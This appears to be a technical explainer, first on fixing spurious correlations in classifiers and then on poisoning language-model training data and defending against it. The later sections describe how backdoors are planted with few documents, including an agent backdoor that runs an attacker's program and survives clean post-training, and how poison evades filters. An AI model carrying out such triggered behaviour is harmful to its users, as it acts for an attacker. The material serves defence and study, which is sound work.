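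4. Train a second model from the start on the enlarged set.

If the first Waterbirds model used only the background, its mistakes would be exactly the 240 exceptions. With $\lambda=20$, the new set would have 1,120 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land, and 1,057 waterbirds and 3,680 landbirds on water. Landbirds would make up 76% of the images on land and 78% of those on water, so the background would be almost useless for predicting the label.

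In practice, the first model also makes other mistakes, and step 3 multiplies any mislabeled examples among them. The developer still needs a validation set with group labels to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines features that the earlier layers have computed. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, assumes that a biased bird classifier has learned features for both the bird and its background but gives the background too much weight. The developer therefore retrains only the last layer, using a dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group.

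That set should be separate from the original training data, because the network may already have memorised its training images. According to Delzer and Bender, Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set and got results similar to Group DRO's. DFR is fast and needs group labels only for the balanced set, but it can't help if the earlier layers never learned the right features.

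A related problem is choosing which version of the network to repair. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that a network with poor worst-group accuracy may have good features and a bad last layer. They save several versions during training and retrain the last layer of each before choosing one. The full method, which also changes how the features are learned, averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. But most of the figures for the other methods come from papers with different set-ups.

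### Making the missing examples

Counterfactual augmentation changes the misleading feature in an existing example and keeps the label. This is easy for Waterbirds, because its images are cut-outs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and every bird could have been pasted onto both land and water backgrounds. For ordinary photographs, a generative model has to make the change.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) also finds out what to change. Delzer and Bender describe it for a model that should recognise smiles but has learned to look at a watermark, which is bolder on most of the smiling faces:

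1. Use an image generator to alter each image slightly until the model changes its answer, say from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. Show the altered image to a teacher, normally a human expert.
3. If the mouth has changed and the teacher sees a smile, discard the image.
4. If only the watermark has changed, add the image to the training set with its original label, "not smiling".
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged set.

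Step 4 adds the images that the data set lacks. CFKD needs no group labels and can fill an empty group, which the other methods here can't do. It also provides a measure of progress, the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. However, it relies heavily on the generator and the teacher. With four altered images for each of 1,000 originals, an expert acting as the teacher has to judge 4,000 images, which may be more work than labelling the originals by group.

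### Correcting for wrong labels

If some labels are wrong at random, the developer can build the error rates into the loss. Let $T_{ij}$ be the chance that an example of true class $i$ has the label $j$. In the earlier example of 200 photographs of dogs and foxes, confident learning estimated that 20 of the 128 real dogs had the label "fox" and 12 of the 72 real foxes had the label "dog", so

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.844&0.156\\0.167&0.833\end{pmatrix}$$

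Forward correction converts the model's probabilities for the true class, $p_i(x)$, into probabilities for the recorded label, and trains on those:

$$\tilde p_j(x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,T_{ij}$$

Suppose the model gives a photograph labelled "fox" a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a fox. The chance of the label "fox" is then $0.9\times0.156+0.1\times0.833\approx0.22$. The loss is $-\log 0.22\approx1.5$, whereas the uncorrected loss would be $-\log 0.1\approx2.3$, so the model receives a smaller loss for disagreeing with a label that may be wrong. When the trained model is used, the developer drops $T$ and takes $p_i(x)$ as the prediction.

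Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by $T^{-1}$, so the expected loss equals the loss on correct labels. For a photograph labelled "dog", the corrected loss is $1.23\,\ell_{\text{dog}}-0.23\,\ell_{\text{fox}}$, which is about $-0.4$ for the same 90% prediction. Negative losses can make training unstable, so forward correction is usually safer.

Both forms assume that errors depend only on the true class. They would do little for a data set like RVL-CDIP, where particular kinds of page almost always have the same wrong label. If one group has more label errors than another, each group needs its own $T$, estimated from a sample with checked labels.

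### What each method requires

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) sorts methods by how much group labelling they need. The table sorts the methods above in the same way.

| Method | Group labels for training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Group weighting | All examples | Regularisation; group labels for validation |
| Group subsampling | All examples | Enough examples in the smallest group; group labels for validation |
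| Group DRO | All examples | Strong regularisation; group labels for validation |
| Just Train Twice | None | Group labels for validation |
| DFR | A balanced set | Good features in the earlier layers |
| CFKD | None | An image generator and a reliable teacher |
| Noisy-label correction | None | Error rates for each class |

### Earlier comparisons

New methods usually perform well in the papers that introduce them, but less well on independent benchmarks. Delzer and Bender cite mixed results from benchmarks including DomainBed, which tests models on kinds of data absent from training. On these benchmarks, ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

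SubpopBench tests how well models handle changes in the proportions of groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints some of the benchmark's worst-group accuracies. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 69.1%, drawing equally from the groups scored 77.7% and Group DRO scored 78.6%. On CelebA, the figures were 62.6%, 87.4% and 89.0%. Most of the gain over ordinary training thus came from balancing the groups. Park and colleagues also ran two newer methods, PDE and ElRep, on a third image set, MetaShift. Both had scored about 89% or more on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, but on MetaShift they scored 78.1% and 72.1%, below the 82.6% of ordinary training.

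Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with specialised methods on four data sets: Waterbirds, CelebA, online comments that may be toxic, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words often signal a contradiction. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The figures are worst-group test accuracies, in percent. The last column shows how far the mean fell when they chose by average validation accuracy instead.

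| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Mean of four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 67.6 | 73.5 | −15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 67.5 | 74.1 | −19.7 |
| Class weighting | 86.1 | 68.0 | 76.2 | −13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 64.9 | 69.6 | −24.4 |
| Group weighting | 87.6 | 69.6 | 78.4 | −17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 78.0 | 80.5 | −14.9 |

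The last column matters most. Switching from ordinary training to Group DRO raised scores by 7 points on average, while choosing settings without group labels lowered them by 10 to 24 points. A developer who can label only some examples by group should therefore label the validation set first.

Class subsampling did worse than no correction. On Waterbirds it keeps 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Group subsampling was by far the fastest method, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for Group DRO. It lost only 1.5 points when Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, while Group DRO lost 10.3 and group weighting lost 12.

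Group DRO's lead comes almost entirely from MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation words appear in only a small part of the dataset, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling MultiNLI's six groups to 1,521 pairs each discards 96% of the data to remove a fairly mild correlation.

### The April 2026 comparison

These tests had at least 56 training examples in the smallest group, and usually many more. Delzer and Bender tested much smaller groups in four of their five image tasks. Those four used synthetic squares, celebrity faces (for two tasks), and slides of lymph-node tissue checked for the spread of breast cancer. For each task they made two training sets, one with a misleading feature tied to both classes and one with it tied mainly to one class. Each set had 800 training images, with only 8 in the smallest groups, and 200 validation images,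 with only 2. The fifth task used a larger set of ovarian follicle images, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

They trained one biased network on each of the nine sets and tried to repair each network with five methods. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate which direction in the network's internal activations corresponds to the misleading feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the nine sets, with true group labels given to every method that needs them.

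| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group | Sets where it had the best group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 6 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, and the only one to help much when the misleading feature was as complex as a person's sex. But it failed on one of the two tissue sets, where the group mean stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, because judging the altered slides takes expert knowledge.

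There are reasons to discount CFKD's lead. Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-authored a later one. The teacher was a model rather than a person, and it was trained on balanced data, which a developer with this problem wouldn't have. DFR had to reuse training images, usually only 32, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost nothing to learn. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images to retrain on, it came within 1.2 points of CFKD's group mean and had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%.

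The study's findings on group labels and model selection depend less on which method performed best. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering attribution maps (SpRAy), but got usable labels on only five of the nine datasets, mostly after drawing the clusters by hand. In one dataset, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. On the follicle dataset, RR-ClArC with automatic labels scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

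Choosing between versions of a model was also unreliable. When a group has only two validation images, measured accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the mean over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, at least one will almost certainly get both right. The problem is worst for methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC. Before tuning on a small group, a developer needs enough validation examples from it to give a usefully narrow confidence interval.

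### Choosing between simple and specialised methods

Group subsampling is the best first attempt if the groups are known and the smallest has at least several dozen examples. It takes little compute, has few settings to tune, and did as well as any other method on Waterbirds. Group weighting with early stopping is worth trying alongside it. Both methods increase the influence of a small group's examples, including any that an attacker planted.

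Group DRO is worth the extra time when balancing would discard a lot of useful data to remove a weak correlation, as in MultiNLI. If the training set has no group labels but the budget covers labelling a few hundred examples, DFR on a separate balanced set is a sensible choice. The evidence for counterfactual methods is strongest when a group has almost no examples, provided an expert can reliably judge the generated ones. A specialised method should have to beat group subsampling when both get the same validation data and the same number of tuning attempts.

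### When to collect new data

Reweighting and resampling reuse the same few examples. If the 56 waterbirds on land include no pelicans, reweighting them can't add one. New data works better when a group is missing or nearly so, its examples are unrepresentative, its labels are systematically wrong, or there are too few examples to test a correction.

Collecting more data in the original proportions is a poor use of money. Another 1,000 images would include about 12 waterbirds on land. Adding 128 images of that group alone would raise it to 184, the size of the next smallest group. The balanced subset would grow from 224 images to 736, and the effective sample size under equal group weights would double, from about 650 to 1,320. Doubling it with the original proportions would take about 4,800 new images. If the validation set has only a handful of examples from the group, the first new images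 of that group should go into the validation set.

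## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

Collecting more data also gives more people a chance to tamper with it. Experiments since 2025 suggest that for some attacks, the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training set. The number needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. Researchers used to state the amount needed as a share, and because the largest training sets contain trillions of tokens, even a small share seemed more than most attackers could supply.

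### Who can poison a training set, and why

Anyone who publishes on the web can get content into a pretraining corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) cites an estimate that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image data sets for about $60.

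Attackers who don't own a website can post comments on other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In its simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of all crawled pages could carry a planted comment past the filters. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, where defences against bots might have stopped many of the comments.

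Fewer people can influence post-training data, among them contractors who write examples, contributors to shared instruction sets, and users whose ratings teach the model which answers people prefer. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate a contractor's staff, but that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have for web poisoning. A malicious model builder could poison all of the data, but most tests of backdoors and defences assume an outsider who controls 5% of it or less, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

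Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. Others want a backdoor or a targeted error, such as a preference for one car maker over another. The attacker's aim determines how much the clean data can counteract the poison.

### General damage depends on the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens in language models' pretraining data and compared each model with a clean twin. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

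$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so the simple argument for $a=2$ leaves something out. That argument starts with a well-trained clean model, which is at a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. With the measured exponents, the damage still shrinks as the share does, so extra clean data dilutes this kind of poison.

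There is less reason to expect that adding clean data will dilute a backdoor, because clean examples without the trigger do little to correct what the model learns about the trigger from poisoned ones.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, and ran every combination three times.

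The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

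Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed depended much more on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In sets of 1,000 examples, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The number is therefore near-constant as the clean data grow only if the other training settings are held fixed.

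The researchers chose gibberish, a simple, low-stakes behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty was already getting documents into the training set at all, and that needing fewer of them doesn't remove it.

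The main experiment also stopped at the end of pretraining. In smaller tests of the German backdoor, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training almost removed it from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But those examples directly countered the planted behaviour by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. Ordinary post-training would do this only for behaviours that developers already train against, such as helping with harmful requests.

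### A backdoor that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour: a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that complete tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. This post-training consisted of training on demonstrations, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning.

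One of the two triggers tested was a kind of file path that can occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to get into something the agent reads. The table gives attack success after all post-training, for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path, any success in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
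| Lowest and highest of three runs | 0.5–30.6% | 24.4–83.5% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Ordinary path, success per try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any success in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an agent with many users, because the attacker may need only one success. However, it gives much higher figures than the success rate per try. The runs also varied so widely that the smallest model's best run did better than the middle-sized model's worst run.

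The content of the poison mattered at least as much as model size. With the same share of poison and the ordinary path, switching to the other style of document lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 92.7% to 3.2%.

The poisoned models looked normal on capability tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command. A test for the backdoor itself could also have missed it if run straight after pretraining. With the ordinary path, the largest model's average was 30.2% at that point, and one of the three runs was at only 1.3%. The first stage of clean post-training raised the average to 92.0% instead of removing the backdoor. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial average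 to the model not having learned the format in which agents receive requests.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

The finding of a near-constant number of documents and the finding that attacks work better on larger models come from experiments with different designs.

| | Souly and colleagues, main runs | Hu and colleagues, main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters |
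| Training text | Grows with the model | The same 100 billion tokens for all |
| Poison | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 0.1% of tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | Running an attacker's program |
| Time of measurement | End of pretraining | After every stage, including post-training |

Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus, so a fixed share of poisoned data was also a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their main runs can't show whether the share or the number matters, but they show that the same poison affected larger models more. Souly and colleagues found that a larger model trained on proportionally more clean text needed no more poison than a small one. The two findings are compatible, because larger models may learn more from each example, as other research suggests, and that could offset any dilution by the extra text.

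Together, the two studies show that 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues also ran their attack using 250 documents, with each model's training corpus proportional to its parameter count. The attack's success rate after post-training was 0.0% in all five runs. The researchers report no results from before post-training for these runs, so it isn't clear whether the models forgot the backdoor or never learned it.

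In their runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, success in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models had more clean text, so the poisoned share fell as size rose, but neither size nor share explains why the middle model's rate was the highest. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

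Other studies also don't find that vulnerability rises steadily with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* planted preferences between rival companies in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. A preference may be easier to remove than a backdoor because it has no trigger, so ordinary training text can contradict it. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship with size. An attack that made models misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and well at 70 billion, but at most 15% of the time on one 8-billion-parameter model. That model was among the most vulnerable to an attack on its refusals.

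Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples of one narrow task. The examples were meant to make the model answer in German when a user mentions the name Michael. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raised the share of German answers to such users from 0% to 72%. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean data gave at most 4%.

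Clarke and colleagues' proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contained both the task and the name, so the model could associate German with the task and behave normally in other conversations. Clean examples of the task without the name rule out that association, which leaves the name as the only cue. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

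No one yet knows whether the 4-billion-parameter result extends to much larger models. For now, developers shouldn't count on a bigger corpus or a bigger model to protect against backdoors.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people now openly poison training data to protest against AI companies. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies faulty material for website owners to feed to the companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and reports a source's claim that its members work for major American AI companies.

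Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 actions against AI described in Reddit communities, and only about 150 of them (4.6%) involved data poisoning. Disguising images so that models learn the wrong things from them was more common. In the laboratory, fewer than 100 images altered with Nightshade, a tool for doing this, can corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt. Later research found that these protections weaken when developers adapt their training or process the images first.

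Zhang and colleagues also found defects in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline, almost the same as the 95.0% for real code. Common Crawl, the public web archive, contained 564 documents from this and similar tools, and one page had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus.

The 564 documents aren't comparable to the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study, which all taught the same response to the same trigger. The protesters' material contains many unrelated errors, so its effect is probably closer to general damage, which depends on the share of poison, and 564 documents are a negligible share of an archive with billions of pages. Zhang and colleagues studied whether the material reaches training data, not how it affects a model trained on it.

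There is no good public evidence that protest poisoning has changed a deployed model. The best-known successes involve search summaries. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews were still describing an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese in February. These tools draw on current web pages when they answer, so they can repeat a false claim from a page even if no model was trained on it.

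Smaller systems may be at greater risk. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the models behind hospital and banking software often have narrower training sets and fewer security checks than commercial chatbots. It gives no example of a successful attack on such a model, but the argument is plausible because a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to change a model in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

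## Keeping poisoned data out and finding what got in

The best time to deal with poisoned data is before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that once a model has learned from a poisoned corpus, the developer may have to retrain it from scratch. A defender should therefore check the sources first, then search the assembled data set, and repair the finished model only as a last resort.

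### Checking sources

A provenance record lists who supplied each item, when the developer downloaded it, and how it has been processed. It helps the developer judge whether an odd example is likely to be malicious and, if a source later turns out to be bad, find everything that came from it. This is hard to do for a whole web corpus, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls for research into verifying provenance at that scale.

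Data can also change after someone has checked them. Many large image sets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer has to download the images again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put different images there. Across ten data sets, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the set.

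The defence is to publish a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and to discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Six of the ten data sets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. *Trainwreck* (2023) recommends a strong hash such as SHA-256, because with a weak one such as MD5 an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's. Harmless resizing or re-encoding changes the hash, so a strict check also discards good images. Checking hashes can't detect a file that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash.

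Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because its public copies are made by a program that visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Moderators undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the copy keeps the edit after they have removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues suggest visiting pages in random order, or waiting before adding new edits and applying any corrections made in the meantime.

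A percentage is the wrong kind of limit on how much data each source can supply if a fixed number of documents is enough for an attack. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents that would be 670,000, far more than the attack in the 250-document study needed. A limit per website also does little against someone who posts comments on thousands of sites. Limits make more sense for fine-tuning data from identifiable contributors. If nobody may supply more than 20 examples, an attacker who needs 50 to 90 has to create three to five accounts. There is little published evidence on how well such limits work.

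Deduplication stops an attacker from submitting the same document hundreds of times, but a language model can easily write hundreds of reworded versions. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They planted backdoors in benchmark questions, had a language model write new training examples from those questions, and removed the examples that were too similar to the originals. The attack success rate stayed at 90% or more. This is only indirect evidence about deduplication, because the filter compared the new examples with the benchmark and not with each other.

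The rewriting removed rare-token triggers completely and invisible-character triggers almost completely, but triggers that were part of the answer format or the topic survived in over 99% of examples. Wu and colleagues also designed their poisoned data to raise benchmark scores, and scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. A developer therefore can't take higher benchmark scores as a sign that a supplier's data are clean.

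### How good a filter has to be

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 5,000 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It leaves 500 poisoned documents, twice as many as in the 250-document study, and discards about 10 million clean ones. About one in 2,200 of the discarded documents is poisoned. Checking them all by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

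The filter would have to catch over 95% of the poisoned documents to leave fewer than 250. A second filter with the same error rates would leave only 50 if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but documents that get past one filter often get past others too.

Losing 1% of a corpus may not matter much if the loss is spread evenly across sources. *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that filters may remove legitimate examples at different rates from different sources, and that removing an example does not prove its contributor was malicious.

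Filtering is far more practical for fine-tuning. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the same filter leaves 5. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 for a successful attack on fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The filter flags about 145 examples, which one person can read in an afternoon.

### Spectral signatures

Poisoned images can look ordinary to a person and still stand out inside a network trained on them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this in a method for labelled data:

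1. Train an ordinary network on the whole data set.
2. For every example in a class, record its representation $r_i$, the vector of activations in one of the network's later layers.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting the class average $\bar r$.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred vectors vary most (their top singular vector).
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
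6. Remove the $1.5k$ examples with the highest scores, where $k$ is the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible.
7. Do the same for the other classes, then train a new network on what is left.

The method works because the trigger is such a good clue to the false label that the network learns to represent it strongly. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance $D$ from the average clean one, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between them. When this is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line and poisoned examples get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that some cut-off separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

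$$D^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, $D$ has to be about 11 times $\sigma$. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a billion, it has to be about 1,100 times $\sigma$. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark. One mark made the network classify 83.3% of marked test images as cats. Filtering the data and retraining reduced this to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst case reported, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

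With $k=250$, the procedure removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, but these were large, uniform classes. The method also needs class labels and a reasonable guess at $k$, which are usually unavailable for a pretraining corpus. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks that poisoned only 1% of the examples succeeded every time.

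### Clustering activations

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use the same kind of representation, the activations of the last hidden layer. They reduce these to a few dimensions and split each class into two clusters with k-means. In their tests, over 99% of the poisoned examples were in a different cluster from the clean ones.

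K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to judge whether either one is poisoned. A cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious, because clean classes tended to split about evenly. A high silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, is another warning sign. The most informative check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how that model classifies the cluster's examples. If the cluster has 300 images labelled "speed limit", and the new model classifies 20 as speed limits and 270 as stop signs, the labels are probably false and the attacker probably started from stop signs.

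Later tests were less encouraging. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that some clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than poisoned sets. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

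These checks can also mistake a small group of real examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, for an attack. A model trained without those images would classify most of them as landbirds, just as it would if their labels were false. Chen and colleagues recommend looking at the images in a cluster before acting, which here would show that the labels are correct.

### Perplexity and loss filters

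The usual filters for poisoned text rely on the poison looking unnatural. A perplexity filter scores each example with a separate language model and removes the least predictable ones, so it should catch a random string inserted into a sentence. A loss filter removes the examples that the model being trained fits worst, on the theory that false labels are hard to learn.

Wu and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on their poisoned data in October 2026, allowing at most 5% false alarms.

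| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests that a model may refuse | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The filter removed the least predictable text, but the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Its AUROC was 0.41, 0.10 and 0.08 on the three tasks. Removing the most predictable text instead would have given 0.59, 0.90 and 0.92. The loss filter had an AUROC of 0.03 or less on every task, so removing the examples with the lowest loss instead of the highest would have separated poisoned from clean text almost perfectly. A likely reason is that all the poisoned examples taught the same simple link, which the model had already learned by the time the researchers measured its loss.

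A defender wouldn't know in advance whether to remove the most predictable examples or the least predictable ones. Removing both doubles the false alarms, and an attacker who expects the defender to remove predictable text can write stranger text. The comparison also used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, whereas a real data set has far more clean ones, many of them easy to predict.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested filters on an attack meant to make a model reveal questions that other people had contributed to its training data. Each poisoned record asked for a question on some topic and gave an ordinary mathematics question as the answer, so nothing in it looked harmful. The researchers mixed 100 of these records with 5,040 genuine ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge, in ten set-ups overall. Five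 set-ups caught nothing. The best caught 39% of the poisoned records, and 37% of the records it flagged were poisoned. The judge caught 4%, and under 2% of the records it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than flagging records at random.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) found that some poison survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including spectral signatures and activation clustering.

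### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *ToxScreen*, from July 2026, tests whether a defender in this position can recover the trigger, using roughly 800 models with known backdoors. The defender can read a model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no clean copy for comparison.

The method that worked was a simple token look-up. The researchers inserted each candidate token into about 150 prompts, counted how often the unwanted behaviour followed, and ranked the tokens by that count. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The method did badly where the backdoor barely worked or where almost any token caused the behaviour. One model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe gave the wrong answer for 97% of random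 tokens, so the trigger's first place there was not evidence that the method had identified it.

Three gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger. They start with an arbitrary string and keep swapping tokens to make the unwanted response more likely. Instead of the trigger, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safeguards without using the backdoor.

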